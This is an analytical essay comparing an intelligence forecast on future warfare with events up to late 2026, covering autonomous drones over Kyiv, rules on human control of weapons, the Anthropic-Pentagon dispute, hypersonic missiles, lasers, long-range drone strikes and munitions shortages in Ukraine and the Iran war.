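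Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to President Zelensky, said that day that Ukraine jams both satellite navigation and radio control over the capital, so the drones fall back on their onboard systems and strike "anywhere." A Shahed that loses its link normally keeps searching for a target until it runs out of fuel, he said, but on 2 December Russia used a different algorithm. *Росія дедалі частіше б’є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей* (2026), which summarizes a Financial Times report, reports him as saying that with this algorithm the drone strikes wherever it is. The next day a jet-powered drone hit a shopping center in the Obolon district and killed at least four people.

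A drone may have been looking for one fixed building and missed it. It may have recognized a type of object, such as a large building or a parked car, or it may have dived without aiming at anything. Only recognizing an object would count as selecting a target, and the damage could look the same in all three cases.

Ivan Luzghin, an analyst whom Kryzhanivska cites, thinks Russia is using the city as a test range, flying by day to calibrate its optical guidance and checking the results in civilians' videos. That would explain why Russia gave up the cover of darkness, but the evidence is circumstantial.

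Russia has a clear motive to give its drones more autonomy. Molfar argues that without a satellite network like Starlink or a chain of relays, Russia can attack only fixed coordinates far behind the front, whereas a drone that selects its own targets could go after moving ones. Molfar adds that mass production would make up for even a 25 percent error rate. That may be true for the attacker, but at that rate about nine drones in an attack of 35 would go after the wrong target, which in a city could easily be someone's home.

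### Swarms

By the analysts' definition, thirty drones over a city are a swarm only if they communicate and adjust to one another, and there is no public evidence that the drones over Kyiv did. The analysts' own example is a 2016 attack in Mosul, in which at least a dozen armed drones dropped grenades and bombs on US special forces. They call these drones a small swarm but give no sign that the drones were communicating.

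A better example is software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian units had used it in combat more than 100 times, typically with one scout drone and two bombers. A person chose the target area, and the drones coordinated with one another to determine which would strike and when. This meets the definition of a swarm, though three drones are far fewer than the word suggests. Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, forecasts that autonomous weapons will transform the battlefield by 2027, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia*.

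Jamming may be part of the reason that swarms are slow to arrive, since it cuts the links that drones need to coordinate.

### Failures

If Beskrestnov is right, the random strikes on Kyiv are the closest thing so far to the failures the analysts feared. But the analysts imagined AI overwhelmed by too much input, while the defenders had deliberately cut off its input. The analysts also worried about weapons attacking friendly forces, and did not mention what a weapon might do over a city if its AI failed.

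Other machines have failed in ways closer to those the paper describes. Reuters reported in August 2025 that a drone boat stalled during a US Navy test off California and another hit it and ran over its deck. In a separate incident, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it. Reuters's sources blamed software failures and human error. The clearest example of a weapon attacking its own side dates from 2003, when American Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American jet over Iraq after their largely automated system classified both as missiles. No comparable case involving AI-guided drones in Ukraine has been confirmed, though an army has little reason to publicize one.

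### Rules on human control

US policy allows autonomous weapons and does not require a person to approve each shot. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires designs to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment. The directive exempts some defensive systems, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

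No treaty on autonomous weapons is in force, but governments have discussed these weapons at the UN since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Many favor banning weapons that cannot be used within the laws of war and restricting the rest. The convention works by consensus, so one country can block a deal, and both Russia and the United States have resisted a binding treaty. Both voted against a call for an agreement in November 2025, which a General Assembly committee passed 156 to 5. The convention's group of experts had until the review conference in November 2026 to finish its work.

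Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen that same month. China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control," according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed on human involvement in all military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Even if both sides meant it, "involvement" is vague enough to cover an officer who draws a search area on a map and launches a drone into it to find a target.

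Requiring a person to approve every attack would be stricter, but it might not give that person much control. Molfar cites a 2025 study by Alexander Blanchard and Laura Bruun of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, who warn that operators tend to trust a machine's suggestions over their own judgment. The faster the software proposes targets, the less time the operator has to check each one, and at the extreme the operator approves them without checking.

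### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 Anthropic, a Pentagon supplier, asked for assurances that the Pentagon would not use its AI model Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that shuts a supplier out of defense contracts.

Anthropic argued that today's models are not reliable enough to control weapons without human oversight and would endanger troops and civilians. The Pentagon replied that it must be free to use what it buys for any lawful purpose, and that elected governments, not companies, should decide how the country fights. Both arguments have force, since a supplier knows its product's weaknesses better than the buyer does, but a military can't easily plan operations around limits that each supplier sets for itself. A refusal to sell would have respected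 both arguments, but the designation went well beyond that.

The courts have split. In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, says the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. Anthropic has denied that it could alter or switch off a model the military is already running. On 13 October it asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November.

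Neither ruling settles whether a language model is fit to control a weapon. The case also has little bearing on the drones over Ukraine, which use small image-recognition programs that anyone can run without a supplier's permission. Claude's military role is in planning systems such as Maven.

### The British forecast for 2040

"The Future of the Battlefield" discusses neither language models nor general AI (systems that match people across most kinds of thinking). The UK Ministry of Defence's *Future Operating Environments 2040*, published in March 2026, calls it "feasible by 2040" that general AI will develop into artificial superintelligence, which would surpass people.

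The British analysts expect the human role to shrink in stages, from approving each action to supervising and then to only starting the process. In some circumstances, people may have no role. The analysts make this conditional on AI that "verifiably outperforms humans," a condition the NIC did not set. The NIC's analysts thought some governments might remove people from firing decisions simply because they didn't object to doing so. Russia's reported use of target-selecting drones fits the NIC's forecast better, since nobody has verified that these drones outperform a human operator.

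The two papers also differ on what happens when communications fail. The NIC's analysts feared that a scattered force would lose cohesion. The British analysts think units may rely on AI to keep operating partly or fully independently, which is roughly how drone makers have already responded to jamming. But the British analysts also warn that an enemy could poison the data behind the AI, and that swarms and autonomous weapons could act faster than leaders trying to keep a crisis from becoming a war.

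The ministry tested its conclusions against five possible future worlds, which the NIC did not do for its battlefield paper. More autonomous weapons appear in all five, so the ministry lists them as a "good bet." It lists superintelligence that replaces general AI and spreads unevenly as "high impact, low probability," a category for which it advises planners to prepare contingency plans or knowingly accept the risk.

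## Long-range strikes, defenses against them and the length of wars

The National Intelligence Council expects hypersonic missiles to make targets much easier to reach by 2040. It thinks these missiles could revolutionize offense, and that directed-energy weapons, which damage targets with laser light or microwaves, could revolutionize defense. Both have now been used in combat, but cheap, slower drones that fly hundreds or thousands of kilometers and explode on arrival have done more to change long-range war.

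### Hypersonic missiles

Most ballistic missiles with a range of several hundred kilometers already exceed five times the speed of sound, so speed alone does not set hypersonic weapons apart. But once its engine burns out, an ordinary ballistic missile follows a curve that defenders can calculate from radar data. The PAC-3, an interceptor fired by the American Patriot system, flies to the point where the two paths should cross and rams the warhead.

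A hypersonic weapon in the strict sense can also turn. If it turns with an acceleration five times that of gravity for ten seconds, it will be about 2.5 kilometers from the position predicted from radar data. At five times the speed of sound it covers 17 kilometers in that time, so the interceptor has only seconds to correct its course.

Few of the missiles that governments and armed groups call hypersonic maneuver this much:

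| Missile | Type | Ability to maneuver | Combat record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinzhal (Russia) | Ballistic missile that a MiG-31 jet launches | Limited, mainly in the final dive | In use since March 2022; a Patriot first shot one down in May 2023 |
| Zircon (Russia) | Cruise missile with an air-breathing engine | Has power throughout its flight, so it can turn | In use since early 2024; Ukraine says Patriots have shot some down |
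| Fattah-1 (Iran) | Ballistic missile with a steerable warhead | In the final phase | Iran says it fired some at Israel in June 2025; no public count of interceptions |
| Palestine-2 (Houthis, Yemen) | Ballistic missile | Unproven | The Houthis say they have fired it at Israel since September 2024; Israel has stopped most Houthi missiles |

Glide vehicles, which the analysts use to illustrate hypersonic flight, have no confirmed combat record in either Ukraine or the Middle East.

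Early results favored the defense. In May 2023 Ukraine said it had shot down six Kinzhal missiles in one night. Its defenses did much worse this autumn, according to NV's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026). They stopped 26 missiles between September and late November, while Frontline Data Lab, a research group, estimated that Russia had fired 248 ballistic and 83 hypersonic missiles. NV's claim that the other 92 percent reached their targets goes too far, since missiles can also miss or malfunction.

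Missile maneuvers may explain part of the decline. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that Russia had apparently modified its Iskander and Kinzhal missiles to swerve and dive steeply just before impact, and that Ukraine's interception rate had dropped from 37 percent to 6 percent within a month.

But a shortage of interceptors alone could explain this autumn's figure. Associated Press' *Why Russia's ballistic missiles are increasingly getting through Ukrainian defenses* (2026) reports that Patriots are the only system Ukraine has that can stop these missiles. President Zelensky says that each month Ukraine receives 12 Patriot missiles, while Russia has been firing about 120 ballistic and hypersonic missiles. If crews fire two interceptors at each target, a month's supply can stop at most six missiles, or 5 percent. The shortage could get worse, since *How can Ukraine defend against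 190 ballistic missiles a month?* (Axe, 2026) puts Russia's capacity at up to 190 launches a month.

"The Future of the Battlefield" correctly predicted that fast, maneuvering missiles would be a "daunting challenge" for defenders. Ordinary ballistic missiles are proving nearly as hard to stop when the defender has too few interceptors.

### Lasers

When the paper came out, directed-energy weapons were "as yet unproven in combat." Israel has since used lasers to shoot down Hezbollah drones, and the US military has acknowledged using them against drones in the Middle East. On 25 November 2026, Zelensky's adviser Serhii Beskrestnov announced that a Ukrainian laser called Blysk had destroyed a jet-powered Shahed (Cook, 2026, *Laser shoots down Russian drone in world first, says Ukraine*). Other lasers had already shot down drones in combat, but Blysk's target was faster than most.

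To stop a drone, a laser has to stay on one spot until the parts inside overheat. Carmine Sky, which makes the Blysk laser, says the weapon can do this from up to one kilometer away. A drone flying straight at the laser at 450 kilometers per hour covers that distance in eight seconds, so one laser might stop one or two drones in a group before the rest arrive.

The analysts thought the cost per shot could fall to nearly zero, and the electricity for a shot already costs almost nothing. A 100-kilowatt beam firing for five seconds delivers about 0.14 kilowatt-hours. Even if the system wastes two-thirds of its power, the electricity costs a few cents. The machine is the expensive part, and Beskrestnov calls the technology "very complex and financially expensive."

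Lasers also have the limits that the analysts listed. They need a clear line of sight, and Cook writes that they work far less well in bad weather. They also need power, so a laser guarding an electrical substation should have its own generator. A day after announcing Blysk's success, Beskrestnov published a list of seven weapons Ukraine needs, with missile defense first and lasers last, as something to develop and study (Katola (2026), in *Ukraine has almost nothing to stop Russia's ballistic missiles*).

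Nobody has publicly shown a laser stopping a hypersonic missile, the use that interested the analysts most. Such a missile would cross the Blysk laser's range in about 0.6 seconds, and its shell already has to withstand intense heat. Microwave weapons have brought down groups of drones in British and American trials, but they have even fewer publicly documented uses in combat than lasers do.

### The cheap long-range drone

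Russia launched about 530 jet-powered Shahed-type drones in August 2026 and more than 2,730 in September. Myronyshena (2026) reported in *Russia could launch 6,500 jet-powered Shahed-type drones at Ukraine in November* that Ukraine's prime minister expected up to 6,500 in November. The newest variant of the Geran-5 has a range of about 1,000 kilometers, carries a 90-kilogram warhead and cruises at over 450 kilometers per hour. Ukrainian military intelligence classes it as a small cruise missile, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s New Geran-5 Drone Is Basically a Cruise Missile*.

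Ukraine is getting better at stopping Russia's jet-powered drones. It intercepted about 55 percent in September, and on 6 December its commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, put the rate at 80 percent or more (Fenbert (2026), in *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*). About 1,230 got through in September. If Russia launched 6,500 in a month and Ukraine stopped 80 percent of them, 1,300 would get through, slightly more than in September despite the higher interception rate.

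Ukraine's own drones fly farther. On 9 September they hit a gas plant in the Russian Arctic, 1,700 miles (about 2,700 kilometers) from the border, according to Altman's *Ukraine Carried Out Its Deepest Drone Strike On Russia Ever* (2026). Noviny.sk's *Rekordný úder Ukrajiny* (2026) gives over 3,300 kilometers, which is the length of the route flown rather than the straight-line distance. On 11 November drones flew nearly 3,000 kilometers to Russia's largest oil refinery, in Omsk, according to TSN's *ЗСУ вгатили по найбільшому НПЗ Росії* (2026).

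Militarnyi's *Deep Strikes in November* (2026) estimates that the month's attacks affected around 60 percent of Russia's refining capacity. "Affected" is a loose term, since a refinery can lose one unit and keep running.

These strikes confirm, long before 2040, the analysts' warning that distance would no longer protect rear areas. Military bases are as vulnerable as refineries. In late November Ukraine said it had damaged three MiG-31s, the type that launches Kinzhal missiles, and two other jets at the Savasleyka air base, some 420 miles from the border (Cole (2026), in *Map Shows Long Range Ukraine Strike That Damaged Five Jets Deep In Russia*).

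However, the analysts expected missiles to be the main threat to such places. They wrote that uncrewed aircraft generally needed large, expensive airframes to operate far from home, and saw small, cheap ones mainly as a help to defenders. This is reasonable for a drone that has to loiter and return, but a one-way attack drone needs fuel for only one trip and an airframe that lasts a few hours, so it can be smaller and cheaper.

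### What an interception costs

The United States has approved the sale of 500 PAC-3 interceptors to Ukraine for $2.1 billion, or $4.2 million each, though the price of such packages often includes support (Mukhina, 2026, *Why Ukraine's new Patriot deal won't solve its biggest air defense problem?*). CNN reported in August 2025, citing a Ukrainian intelligence source, that a Shahed-type drone cost Russia about $70,000. At these prices, one interceptor costs as much as 60 drones, or 30 if a jet engine doubles the drone's price.

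Ukraine avoids that trade. Mobile gun crews and interceptor drones stop most of the slow drones, according to Zoria (2026) in *Ukraine's sky has two kinds of threats now*. An interceptor drone costs a few thousand dollars. If one that costs $3,000 hits half the time, Ukraine spends $6,000 on average to destroy a $70,000 Shahed, so the defender has the cost advantage. Drapatyi says Ukraine now stops 95 to 100 percent of these older drones, depending on the weather.

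Jet-powered drones upset this balance because they can outrun most interceptor drones. F-16s shoot down 40 percent of the jet-powered drones that Ukraine destroys, Drapatyi says, and air-to-air missiles for them are running short. Such missiles commonly cost several hundred thousand dollars. That may still be worth paying to save a power plant, so the defender has more to consider than the price of the drone.

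### The four ways of fighting

The opening of the US-Israeli war on Iran came close to what the analysts call fast offense. On 28 February 2026, a sudden wave of strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and other senior officials. "The Future of the Battlefield" predicted that hypersonic weapons would let an attacker strike with little visible build-up, but the United States spent January and February assembling its largest force in the region since 2003, and the attack relied heavily on aircraft and slower cruise missiles. Iran was still able to fire missiles and drones at Israel and at American bases, where the Washington Post later counted at least 228 damaged or destroyed structures and pieces of equipment.

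Zone defense has done better. Ukraine had almost no navy left in 2022, but its missiles and explosive drone boats pushed Russia's Black Sea Fleet away from the Ukrainian coast. Eliot Cohen, in Jones and Daniels's volume, puts the fleet's losses at more than 30 percent. In 2023 Ukraine reopened a shipping route to its ports without Russia's consent. This is much as the analysts imagined, except that Ukraine has also used such boats to attack Russian ships in port and the bridge to Crimea.

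Dispersal, the basis of distributed warfare, helped Ukraine survive the first days of the invasion. In a 2022 paper for the Royal United Services Institute, Mykhaylo Zabrodskyi, Jack Watling and colleagues found that Russia struck about three-quarters of Ukraine's fixed air defense sites in the first 48 hours but only about a tenth of the mobile ones. Ground troops in the kill zone have since spread out too.

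The analysts went further, suggesting that armies might no longer need to mass to achieve their objectives. The war doesn't yet support this idea. Scattered infantry can hold a line and slip through gaps in the enemy's, but neither army has found a way to turn such gains into a rapid breakthrough.

Hybrid warfare is the hardest of the four to assess, because those who wage it try to keep their role deniable. Ships' anchors have damaged several cables and a gas pipeline in the Baltic Sea since 2023. Finland prosecuted officers of the tanker Eagle S over cables cut in December 2024, but a Helsinki court dismissed the case in October 2025 for lack of jurisdiction. In January 2025 the Washington Post reported that American and European security officials were leaning toward the view that the recent damage was accidental.

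The evidence of Russian sabotage is stronger on land than at sea. Investigators in several countries linked Russian military intelligence to incendiary parcels that caught fire at courier depots in Germany, Poland and Britain in July 2024. "The Future of the Battlefield" listed undersea cables as a target and deniable proxies as a method, so it anticipated this kind of campaign well. The sabotage has not stopped European aid to Ukraine.

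### Weaker states and armed groups

"The Future of the Battlefield" uses the attack of 14 September 2019 on Saudi oil plants at Abqaiq and Khurais as its example of a weaker actor achieving a strategic effect. It attributes the attack to Iran, which denied responsibility. About 25 drones and cruise missiles got past expensive air defenses and stopped roughly half of Saudi production. Oil prices rose about 15 percent on the next trading day, but Saudi Arabia restored most of its output within weeks and prices soon fell back. The attack proved that cheap weapons could reach a vital target, but its economic effect was too brief to prove much more.

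The 2026 war is better evidence. Iran responded to the February strikes by blocking trade through the Strait of Hormuz, and in August tanker traffic was still down 90 percent (Hilotin, in *Six months into the Iran war, Hormuz is still a chokepoint*). The blockade set off a worldwide fuel crisis. Iran did this against the world's strongest navy, but its position beside a narrow strait helped as much as its drones and missiles, and few other weak states have such a target within reach.

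The Houthis, an armed group that controls much of northern Yemen, have a similar advantage. From late 2023 their missiles and drones drove many shipping companies away from the Red Sea and onto the long route around Africa. Iran supplied much of their technology, so an armed group can acquire such weapons without bearing the full cost if a state is willing to pay. This weakens the suggestion in "The Future of the Battlefield" that advanced missiles may stay with great powers and wealthy states.

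### Striking first

The paper's most serious warning is about leaders who attack because they fear losing their missiles. Suppose a leader believes the enemy is about to strike with probability *p*. If the enemy does strike, a leader who waited loses *L*, the value of the weapons destroyed on the ground. If the enemy was not going to strike, a leader who attacks loses *V*, the harm from an unnecessary war. Attacking looks better when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*V*, that is, when *p* exceeds *V*/(*V* + *L*).

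If losing the arsenal and fighting an unnecessary war are equally bad, the leader attacks only when an enemy strike seems more likely than not. If losing the arsenal is three times as bad, a 25 percent chance is enough. Missiles that are hard to stop raise *L* for both sides, and each side knows the other is making the same calculation.

No crisis since 2021 is a clear case of a country attacking first because it feared losing its missiles to an imminent attack. India and Pakistan attacked each other's air bases in May 2025, but India began its strikes in retaliation for a massacre of tourists, and the two sides agreed to a ceasefire after four days. Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, and Israel and the United States did so in February 2026, both times largely to stop Iran from becoming more dangerous later.

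Iran's behavior counts somewhat against the argument. It didn't fire first in February, even though it had lost many launchers in June 2025 and then watched American forces gather for weeks. A likely reason is that *V* was very large for Iran, which could not expect to win a war against the United States. The warning may apply better to rivals of similar strength, such as the United States and China, which have not had a crisis serious enough to test it.

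Arsenals have become easier to attack, and not only with hypersonic weapons. In June 2025 Ukraine hid 117 small drones in trucks and flew them into Russian air bases, where they destroyed or damaged bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Russia responded with further conventional strikes and did not use nuclear weapons.

### Deadlier, but not decisive

Russia expected a quick victory in February 2022. By January 2026 the war had lasted longer than the Soviet Union's war with Germany. That month CSIS estimated that Russia had suffered about 1.2 million casualties, including up to 325,000 dead, and that Ukraine had suffered 500,000 to 600,000, including up to 140,000 dead. Russia held about a fifth of Ukraine but had taken less than 1.5 percent of it since the start of 2024. In its main offensives it was advancing 15 to 70 meters a day.

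Whether the war in Ukraine is "more deadly" depends on the comparison. It is far deadlier than most conflicts since 1945, but new weapons haven't made it deadlier than the industrial wars of the last century. The upper estimate of Russian deaths works out at about 230 a day, while France, with less than a third of Russia's present population, lost nearly 900 a day in the First World War. The danger to civilians is growing, however. Fenbert reports that the United Nations found 95 percent more civilian deaths in October 2026 than in October 2025.

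Estimates of the dead in the Iran war range from about 9,000 to more than 15,000 across the region, most of them in Iran and Lebanon. A ceasefire in April and a memorandum in June failed to end the war, and fighting resumed in July. By late August Iran's government was under economic siege but still in power, and *After six months, the Iran war has reached its endgame* (Nakhoul, 2026) called the result "a costly stalemate." *Outgunned, But Not Outplayed* (Shuker and Milburn, 2026), written soon after the fighting resumed, overstated Iran's position when it said Iran was "dictating the terms of the peace."

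The United States had not achieved its aims either, as the dispute over Iran's nuclear program remained unresolved (Ben Ari, 2026, *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted*). In mid-November each government still believed that delay favored it, and diplomats warned that fighting could resume before they found a way out of the stalemate (Nakhoul and Irish, 2026, *Trump and Tehran gamble on time as Iran war stalemate deepens*).

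Other recent wars have been decisive. Azerbaijan took the rest of Nagorno-Karabakh in about a day in September 2023, and Syrian rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in less than two weeks in late 2024. In both cases the losing side had lost its outside support. Ukraine and Russia have both kept theirs, and Iran is too large to subdue from the air.

### Ammunition and factories

Long wars use up weapons faster than peacetime factories replace them. The analysts discuss 3-D printing near the front, but not stockpiles or how quickly a country can expand production. Cohen considers the importance of industrial output one of the main lessons of recent wars, and notes that even Russia, which had kept a system for wartime production, needed help from North Korea and Iran.

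Patriot interceptors are the clearest example of the problem. Lockheed Martin delivered more than 600 PAC-3s of the latest type in 2025 and hopes to reach 2,000 a year by the end of 2030. At this autumn's pace, Russia would fire over 1,400 ballistic and hypersonic missiles at Ukraine in a year. Firing two interceptors at each missile would take more than 2,800 a year, which exceeds the 2030 target, and the United States and its other allies also need PAC-3s.

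The war with Iran has made the shortage worse. Associated Press estimates that the war cut the American stock of Patriot interceptors by at least 65 percent, although the Pentagon says its arsenal remains deep. Ukraine's 500 new interceptors won't arrive until after 2030, and NV cites a Financial Times report that the Pentagon is delaying about 60 others, including some that European countries have already paid for. Ukraine is developing a cheaper system, Freya. For now it is also attacking Russian launchers, and Zelensky has asked President Trump to help get permission to use Starlink to find them inside Russia.
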